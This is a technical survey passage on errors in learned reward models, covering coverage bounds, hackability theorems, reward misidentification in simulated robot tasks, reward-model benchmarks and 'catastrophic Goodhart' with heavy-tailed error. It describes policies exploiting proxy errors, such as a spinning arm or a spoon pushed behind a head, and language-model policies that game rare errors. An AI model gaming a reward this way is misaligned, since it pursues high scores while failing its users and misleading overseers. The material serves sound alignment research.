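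Choices that appear only once or twice are nearly as uncertain. Suppose a good response has a true reward 1 higher than a poor one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge still prefers the poor response 27% of the time. Hundreds of comparisons between the two would show which is better. A single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the poor response, and training then pushes its score above the good one's. If 100 poor responses are each compared once with a good one, about 27 of them end up with the higher score. The largest error is then almost certain to be large, even if these responses are too rare to affect the average error.

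Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that a single misleading comparison involving a poor response can lead to a bad policy. Their example has three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best one makes up more than half of the sampled responses. They study several methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model. Each method has about a 10% chance of learning a policy whose expected reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best policy it could have represented. This holds for datasets of any size, because extra comparisons do not help if still only one involves the poor response.

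### Average error and the coverage coefficient

Training does control the average error on responses like those in the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it as the mean squared error under the reference policy π_ref. With r̂ for the proxy and r* for the true reward, this is

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over responses y drawn from π_ref.

(This ε has nothing to do with the noise level in D-REX.) A new policy π gives the same responses in different proportions. Its average error is

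Σ π(y) × |r̂(y) − r*(y)| = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × |r̂(y) − r*(y)|.

The right-hand side is the average, under the reference policy, of a probability ratio times an error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average squared error is ε². The average squared ratio is

C = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)]² = Σ π(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)],

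which is the coverage coefficient, the average of the ratio under the new policy. It follows that

average error under π ≤ √(C × ε²).

An unchanged policy has C = 1. If the new policy always gives one response, which the reference policy gives with probability p, then C = 1/p. With ε = 0.01, the limit grows as follows:

| How often the reference policy gives the response | C | Limit on the error |
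|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 time in 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The error can reach these limits. Suppose a proxy is perfect except on one response in 10,000, where it is wrong by 1. Its mean squared error is 1/10,000, so ε = 0.01. A test on ordinary responses would probably miss the fault, but a policy that always gives this response has an error of 1.

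The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio used in the coverage coefficient C. C is at least exp(KL), so a divergence of 5 nats means C is at least 148. Best-of-N cannot make any response more than N times as probable, so its C is at most N.

To turn this limit on the error into a limit on the loss, the three gaps from the start of this section serve again. For an exact maximiser of the proxy, the middle gap is still at most zero, and

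loss ≤ √(C(π*) × ε²) + √(C(π̂) × ε²).

The first term is small if the reference policy gives the best responses reasonably often. The second is small only if the reference policy also gives the optimiser's chosen responses reasonably often, and a plain maximiser can choose very rare ones. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that penalises large probability ratios needs only coverage of the best responses, up to a constant factor.

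The distribution in the denominator has to be the one that produced the data. When developers train on comparisons of responses from other models, as they often do, a policy can stay close to its starting point while moving far from the data. Rashidinejad and Tian's example relies on this.

### A limit on every algorithm

In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than this. Huang and colleagues consider any method that has access to the proxy and the reference policy but no other information about the true reward. Take any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the reference policy allows. They prove that there is a true reward, a proxy with mean squared error of at most ε², and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C, such that the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least

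¼ × √(C × ε²).

In the proof, the proxy reward is zero for every response. The true reward is chosen after the algorithm outputs a policy, to make that policy a bad choice. If the policy is far from the reference policy, the true reward is low on the responses it makes more likely, so the reference policy would have been better. If it is close, the true reward is high on rare responses to which it gives too little probability, so a policy that produced them more often would have been better. Both constructions put the large errors on responses with large probability ratios, because errors on rare responses add little to the mean squared error.

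With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the unavoidable loss is 0.25. But the proof doesn't restrict the true reward to a fixed range, so for very large C the formula can give losses that are impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof also shows only that some combination of rewards produces this loss. Real errors may occur where they do less harm, or in a direction that does none.

Huang and colleagues found an example of this in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. For one problem, they compared the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers from a small language model. The most accurate, ArmoRM, gave at least one correct answer a higher score than every incorrect one in the sample, so best-of-N with a large N would pick a correct answer. Errors that only lower a bad answer's score do no harm, but they still count towards ε².

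### How large coverage coefficients become

For language models, the coverage coefficient can be so large that the guarantee is useless. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an average probability ratio above exp(25), or 72 billion, from an earlier RLHF training run. If C is exp(25) and ε is 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.01 × exp(12.5), or about 2,700. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1 anyway. A limit of 0.1 would require ε below 0.0000004.

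Ye and colleagues also compared two language models from Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, on 15,000 prompts. The average KL divergence between them was 456.4 nats, which implies that C is at least exp(456), or about 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

Such numbers arise because probability ratios multiply. A 100-token response has a ratio of exp(25) if the new policy makes each token 28% more probable. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If the ratio for each action can be as high as c, the ratio for a trajectory of H steps can be as high as cᴴ.

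Their simplest example suggests a way to avoid this problem. An agent has one state and two actions, and the data come from a policy that chooses between them with equal probability. For a policy that always takes the first action, the probability ratio is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, over 25 steps, but only 2 for each individual action. There are only two rewards to learn, and the data contain plenty of examples of both.

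The same is true of the two drivers' route. Nobody drove A's first leg followed by B's second, so the coverage coefficient for this trip is infinite over whole trips, but it is 2 over individual legs because each leg appears in half of the recorded trips. Using the coefficient over legs requires the reward error to be small on each leg, and the rival proxy showed that rankings of whole trips do not ensure this.

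Text offers less room for this kind of saving. If the state is all the text so far, two responses that differ in their first word never reach the same state again. Data about one response can then help with the other only if the proxy treats different texts as alike in some respect.

### Coverage of features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse proxies that do this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

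r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

The φs are the features of response y and the θs are their weights. In a language model, the features can be the output of the pre-trained network without its last layer. Because the same weights apply to every response, each comparison provides information about responses that never appeared in the data.

Zhu and colleagues first bound the proxy's error on the compared pairs. With n comparisons and d features, the typical error in the predicted reward difference between two compared responses shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The constant multiplying √(d/n) grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. One reason is that a judge almost always picks the better of two responses with very different rewards, so these choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

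The next step extends this limit to a new policy. Let x be the difference in average features between the new policy and some familiar behaviour. Let Σ be the matrix that describes how features differed within the compared pairs, the average of each feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. Then

error in the predicted difference ≤ typical error on compared pairs × √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

The square root replaces √C. It is small if the compared responses varied in the same feature directions as x, and it does not depend on how probable the new responses were. With a single feature, it is the size of x divided by the typical difference in the data. The best policy can therefore be far from everything in the data, as long as the comparisons varied the features that matter.

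A feature that never varies in the data does no harm if the policies don't differ in it either. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight, but that weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect the choice. Similarly, if every response in the data is in English, there is no way to learn from the comparisons how much people value English, but this matters only if the new policy switches to another language.

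The speed example shows how much depends on the assumed form of the reward. Suppose a judge compares each pair of the speeds 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the typical error in the predicted differences is 0.01. How accurately the proxy then compares speed 10 with speed 3 depends on which features the reward may use:

| Assumed form of the reward | Multiplier | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁v | 4.9 | 0.05 |
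| θ₁v + θ₂v² | 77 | 0.77 |
| θ₁v + θ₂v² + θ₃v³ | Unlimited | None |

In the first row, the new difference in speed is 7 and the typical difference within a pair is √2, which gives a ratio of 4.9. In the second row, the data only weakly separate v from v², because both rise over the observed range. In the third row, three speeds provide only two independent differences, too few to determine three weights. The cubic reward that agreed with r = v at all three speeds belongs to this row. All three rows use the same comparisons, and comparisons of three speeds alone cannot rule out the third form.

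This also affects how to interpret Ye and colleagues' figures. They define their own coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, across a set of candidate models, of a candidate's squared error under the new policy to its mean squared error on the data. In the first row of the table, the corresponding number is 4.9², or about 24, although the probability ratio is infinite because no recorded speed is near 10. A probability ratio of exp(25) rules out a guarantee that treats every response as unrelated to the others, but not one that relies on shared features. This may be why RLHF can improve language models despite such ratios.

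It is unclear how far real reward models satisfy the assumption. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, but acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, let them change while fitting the reward. A feature can also mean something different outside the data, as game length did in Pong. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the proxy's accuracy on unsupported responses was only somewhat better than chance. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over, but much less than fixed, correct features would allow.

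At the other extreme, each response has its own weight and shares no features with the others. Comparisons then determine the rewards only if they link all the responses in a chain, as when one judge compares A with B and another compares B with C. A response outside the chain could have any reward.

Even when the data cover the best policy's features, choosing the policy that maximises the fitted reward can fail, because an action that the data barely cover may receive the highest score by mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this policy loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons, n. In the same problem, a pessimistic method, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

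### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

All these guarantees limit how much true reward a maximiser can lose. A stricter standard would require that increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if there are two policies such that the first has a higher return under one reward and the second has a higher return under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

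They prove that hardly any proxy meets this standard when the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help.

The standard is so demanding because the agent can randomise. Suppose one reward function assigns 0, 2 and 3 to three outcomes, and another assigns them 0, 2 and 5. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so an agent that can only pick an outcome cannot raise one reward while lowering the other. The pair becomes hackable once the agent can also toss a coin between the best and worst outcomes. The toss has an expected reward of 1.5 under the first function and 2.5 under the second, so only the second ranks it above the middle outcome.

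The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted. Small changes to a randomised policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless the proxy and true rewards rank every policy identically, at least one of these shifts raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

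If the agent has only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the kitchen, which it ignores, is never worth more than the room it might replace. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

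A small change in the true reward can determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for finite sets. The corrected theorem guarantees an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not give all policies the same value, as long as the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one straight line.

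Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as goals to optimise fully. They add that their strict definition of hackability weakens this conclusion, and *Correlated Proxies* considers the definition clearly too restrictive. The definition counts any disagreement, however small, and covers policies that an optimiser might never reach. A proxy that is wrong by 0.01 in a few states is usually hackable, but with γ = 0.99 the policy that maximises it exactly loses at most 2 out of a possible 100 units of return.

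## Accurate predictions that still produce bad policies

The usual test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons during training and count how many the model then predicts correctly. Like a low average error, a high score can hide large errors on rare behaviour. One reward model in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) predicted 93% of held-out comparisons correctly, but a robot that trained on it to scratch a person's itch succeeded in about 1% of attempts. Tien, He and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases like this, where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but yields a bad policy when maximised.

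### Features that matter and features that only correlate

A judge's preference depends on the true reward, which depends on some features of the behaviour. Other features don't affect the true reward but may still correlate with it in the data. Tien and colleagues call these distractors. The judge's errors add noise to the labels, and the reward model's input may lack some features that matter to the judge.

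In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward for size and a reward for redness fit these choices equally well. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The choice between a large blue box and a small red one depends on the difference between the weights, and the data contain no information about that difference.

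The correlation does not have to be perfect. If the larger box is red in 99 comparisons out of 100, a model that uses only colour is 99% accurate. A held-out test doesn't expose the mistake, because the test comparisons come from the same source and contain the same correlation.

### High accuracy and low success rates

The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must carry food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written true reward, which Tien and colleagues used to label the comparisons without error.

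They generated 324 trajectories per task by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy. They compared every pair, which gave 52,326 labels. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the proxy and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
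|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on proxy | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Proxy return, policy trained on proxy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Proxy return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the good policy has a lower proxy return than the bad one in all three tasks. A better optimiser would therefore not have chosen the good policy, which rules out a failure of reinforcement learning as the cause of the bad policies.

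HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the T-REX experiments, is an example of optimiser failure. With the same number of comparisons, the policy trained on the proxy had a true return of 1,237, while the policy trained on the true reward reached 3,447. But the proxy assigned a return of 191 to the first policy and 816 to the second, so it ranked them correctly and the optimiser had failed to find the better behaviour. Tien and colleagues attribute the proxy's success to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as input.

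More data helped in some tasks. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then 60% as the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326. In Reacher, the success rate never exceeded 10%, and the largest dataset produced the most accurate proxy but the worst policy. That policy had a true return of −42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest dataset.

### Why the feeding robot moves past the mouth

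In nearly all the Feeding data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values for positions behind it. Ignoring the other parts of the task, the true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. A rival reward, −x, uses the signed distance instead:

| Spoon position | x | True reward, −\|x\| | Rival reward, −x |
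|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Near the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards are identical whenever the spoon is in front of the person. Suppose 2% of the test comparisons involve a spoon behind the head, and the rival reward misranks all of them. Its accuracy is still 98%, about the same as the real proxy's. But a policy that maximises the rival reward moves the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

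The reward model had learned something close to the rival. It correctly scored spilling food below feeding the person, but it scored moving the spoon towards and behind the person's head higher than either. The full task also rewards food that reaches the mouth, which may be why the robot still succeeded in 60% of attempts.

This kind of one-sided variation is especially common in suboptimal data. Many quantities, such as the position of a spoon or the length of an answer, have a best value in the middle of their range. If every trajectory falls short of that value, more always looks better, and the data don't show where increasing the quantity stops helping. The proxy for Pong had a similar flaw because it was trained on defeats and learned to reward longer games.

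To prevent this, the data needed more runs that went too far, with labels that ranked them low. Adding good trajectories is not enough. The data already included noise-free runs by the expert policy, and a run that ends at the mouth is the best one in the data under both rewards.

### What makes misidentification worse

Distractors did the most visible damage in Reacher, where the reward model's input included the arm's joint angles and rotation speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. In the training data, fast rotation happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the model learned a small positive weight for it. A weight of 0.1, for example, adds only 0.2 to the reward at an ordinary speed of 2, but adds 10 at a speed of 100. The policy folded up the arm and spun it as fast as possible, even though the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach on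 the test data.

Removing the distractors from Reacher's input improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the difference between the spoon's and the mouth's positions, which the reward model needs.

A larger reward model helped consistently only in Feeding with the largest dataset, and it tended to hurt when data were scarce.

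Noise in the labels also made the policies much worse, although test accuracy barely changed. When Tien and colleagues sampled labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, fewer than 3% were wrong, but policy performance fell sharply. One model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than a model with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. They also simulated a judge who skips any comparison between two bad trajectories. The resulting proxy was at least as accurate as one trained on all the comparisons, but it led to a far worse policy. The skipped comparisons may be the proxy's only evidence about which kinds of failure are worst, even if the judge considers them uninformative.

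Hiding relevant information had the largest effect. In one version of Feeding, removing the inputs that describe the food cut the success rate of the policy trained on the proxy from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without those inputs. The policy therefore didn't need them to do the task, but the reward model needed them to learn the reward that the labels reflected.

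In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though its inputs contained all the necessary information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. Adding data, using larger models and removing distractors did not produce a policy that scratched successfully. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory before it learns a rule that combines several conditions.

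### Choosing comparisons and explaining them

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks for studying the same problem when all the trajectories come from a fixed dataset. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model may then learn to reward still water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere.

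At most 10% of the trajectories had low returns, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare. These data are mostly good, unlike those in the T-REX experiments, but they have a similar gap in that few trajectories show an agent standing still in the wrong place.

Their remedy, IMPEC, spends half of its labelling budget in the simpler tasks on random pairs and the other half on building a single ranked list:

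1. A reward model that represents its own uncertainty estimates which new trajectory's rank would be most informative.
2. A judge compares that trajectory with a few others until its place in the list is clear.
3. The algorithm infers how the trajectory compares with everything else in the list, and adds those comparisons to the training data.

A ranked list of 30 trajectories without ties yields 435 pairwise comparisons, although the judge makes far fewer. The list also supplies the kind of comparison whose absence misled T-REX in the example by Kim and colleagues.

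In the Lava task, where the agent must also avoid dangerous cells, the average return over five runs was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with standard preference learning. The standard method's results varied widely because some runs learned the right goal and others the wrong one. In a further 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Choosing informative pairs without building the ranked list also led to six failures. The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used, to become as consistent as IMPEC. IMPEC may be sensitive to labelling errors, because one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranked list and produce many wrong comparisons.

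Another approach is to ask judges for their reasons. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard reward model that learned from camera images predicted 83% of ordinary held-out comparisons correctly, but only 17% when the colours were swapped. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was mostly relying on colour.

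Their method attaches a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and uses a language model to turn that reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. Training then makes the reward model predict the preference from the part of its representation along that direction, and discourages it from using the rest. When the method learned four tasks together from images, its accuracy with swapped colours was at least 96% in every task. Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on standard rewards.

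Some of this improvement came from the data. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, and training on all four raised even the standard model's accuracy on swapped picking from 17% to 53%. The reasons from the simulation were also always correct, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

### Tests of language reward models

Reward models for text face the same ambiguity, because qualities such as truthfulness, completeness and length tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect with a known reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They trained reward models on datasets in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.9, then tested each model on ordinary held-out pairs and on pairs in which the two were negatively correlated.

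| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The drop from the top row to the bottom is less than 2 points on the ordinary test and almost 7 on the reversed test. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal practice.

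Public benchmarks can contain similar cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches text datasets for superficial features that predict the label. In one of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, the program found that length and formatting helped to identify the rejected responses. A model that relies on such cues could score well for the wrong reason. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Many reward models do little better than guessing on its hardest pairs.

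How well benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy depends on the optimiser. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the others. They then compared the proxies' ranking by accuracy with the ranking of the resulting policies by gold score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

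Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a wider gap. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model's average score on a set of standard tasks was 54.1. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also did best of the 17 with best-of-16, but PPO training with it raised the average only to 54.5. Training with a reward model that had a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

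Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to how the reward models were built. The one that worked with PPO started from the same language model as the policy and was trained on similar prompts, while the top scorer started from a different model. They advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one for their own policy, instead of using the published model.

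*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) later used 13 reward models to train four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The paper argues that accuracy counts many harmless errors. For example, if a reward model ranks a bad response too high but still scores it below the policy's current average, training usually does not make that response more likely. Leaving such errors out of the accuracy measure usually made it better at predicting improvement, but the prediction remained weak.

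A weak correlation does not prove that the rewards were misidentified. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. The control from the robot experiments could distinguish poor optimisation from a wrong proxy. If the proxy scores known good responses above the policy's own, the optimiser has not maximised the proxy, but if it scores them below, the proxy ranks them wrongly.

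### Checks before deployment

Even 93% or 99.5% accuracy on held-out data from the same source cannot rule out misidentification. Plots of predicted against true return have the same weakness if they include only trajectories from competent agents. Even a direct comparison with the true reward can mislead if it uses the wrong states. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards in Feeding using EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot change the best policy and gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0.

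| States used for the comparison | Proxy trained on noisy labels | Proxy trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| States visited during reinforcement learning | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The noisy proxy looks better on the training data and worse where the policy actually goes.

Tests that break a correlation can reveal the problem before any policy is trained. Developers can swap the colours of the cubes, or move the spoon past the mouth and see whether the score falls. For text, they can change one superficial property of a response and keep its content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edits to add superficial cues to rejected responses. Retraining three reward models on the edited pairs made them more robust to these cues than training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. But these tests detect only the cues that a person or search program varies.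 *UNMASK* found no superficial cues in one RewardBench 2 subset after trying 95 candidates. The subset may have contained none, or the program may have been unable to express them.

We can measure how far the policy has moved from the training data without first guessing what the reward model got wrong. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the data from those of the optimised policy, and used it to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. In Feeding, the two estimates summed to 4.7 when the reward model's input included information about the food and 45.7 when it did not. Smaller differences were less informative. In Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels slightly reduced the divergence, from 7.4 to 6.7. A successful policy can also show a large shift, since outperforming the training data may require behaving differently from it.

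The most direct check is to optimise the proxy in a simulation or another safe setting, then ask people to compare the resulting behaviour with behaviour they already know to be good. If they prefer the familiar behaviour but the proxy scores the new behaviour higher, the reward is misidentified. This check covers only the policies and situations that people examine, so a stronger optimiser could still find another error.

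The fault may be hard to fix even after it is found. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of labelling the policy's own trajectories and retraining, but the policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low.

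## How choosing the highest score selects for error

Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and a proxy scores each one with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The proxy is right on average, but the response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. Real responses also differ in quality, so the highest score reflects both quality and error. How much each contributes depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they fall mostly on good or bad responses.

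Let V be the true reward of a response drawn from the reference policy, X the proxy's error, and U the proxy reward:

U = V + X.

### Normally distributed error

The simplest case assumes that V and X are independent, so good and bad responses have the same mix of errors, and that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Measure each from its average, and let k be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward:

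k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The quantity V − kU has no covariance with U:

cov(V − kU, U) = var(V) − k × (var(V) + var(X)) = 0.

When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The average of V − kU is therefore 0 whatever the value of U, which gives

expected V, given U = kU.

On average, a response that scores U above average is only kU better than average, and the rest of the excess is error. If V and X both have a variance of 1, then k = ½, so half of the excess is error on average.

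U then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-100 therefore has an expected proxy reward of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 and an expected true reward of half that.

| N | Proxy reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
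| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Because of the proxy's error, it takes about 3,000 draws to reach a true reward of 2.51, which a perfect proxy would reach with 100. The true reward still keeps rising with N. With a mean squared error of 1 and N = 100, the winner's average error is 1.77, far below the maximum of 10 that the coverage guarantee allows.

### Why independent error usually only wastes effort

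A similar result holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it doesn't require normal distributions. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) × exp(X/τ). If V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of errors but not the distribution of true rewards. The true rewards therefore have the same distribution as if the policy had trained on V with the same τ, so a smaller τ never lowers their average.

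Raising the error adds divergence. If V and the error X are normally distributed with unit variance and τ = 0.5, training raises the mean of each by 2. The resulting divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from raising the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states the limiting version as Theorem 4. If V and X are independent, very large values of each are rare enough, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as τ approaches 0.

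Selecting the highest scores directly needs a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the proxy is perfect, except that a bug adds 10 to the score of one response in a million, regardless of quality. Responses that score at least 3 have an average true reward of 3.28. Almost all responses that score at least 6 have the bug, so their average true reward is close to 0. The average returns to 3.28 only at a threshold of 13, where a response with the bug needs a true reward of at least 3. So even an independent error that never exceeds 10 can make the average true reward fall over part of the range as the threshold rises. Independent normal error can't do this because it has no isolated cluster of large values.

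### Heavy-tailed error

Some distributions produce extreme values much more often than a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every t > 0,

exp(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Financial returns are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed distribution. A simple mathematical example is an error that is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. On average, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and 100 once in a million. A normal error with unit variance exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws.

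With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(X/τ) is infinite for every τ, so the argument from the KL penalty breaks down. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows what can happen instead. Pick a high threshold t and change the policy so that errors above t occur with probability 10/t, while everything else keeps its relative frequency. In the example, an error above t averages 1.5t, so these responses add about 15 to the average proxy reward whatever the threshold. The divergence is roughly

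(10/t) × log((10/t) / P(X > t)).

The logarithm grows slowly as t rises, while the factor in front of it shrinks quickly:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 nats |

Raising the average of a normal distribution with unit variance by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. Theorem 2 generalises this to light-tailed rewards, whose average can rise only a limited amount for a given divergence.

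Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, where some policy can always produce the required mix of responses. That policy answers almost every prompt as the reference policy would, but very rarely gives a response with an enormous error. Its proxy reward can be as high as one likes, while its true reward is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation achieves nothing, rather than that it does harm.

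The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both the proxy reward and the divergence grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence fixed. A policy can then change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once the average proxy reward is high, exploiting larger errors raises it most, and the policy can stay within the fixed divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall back.

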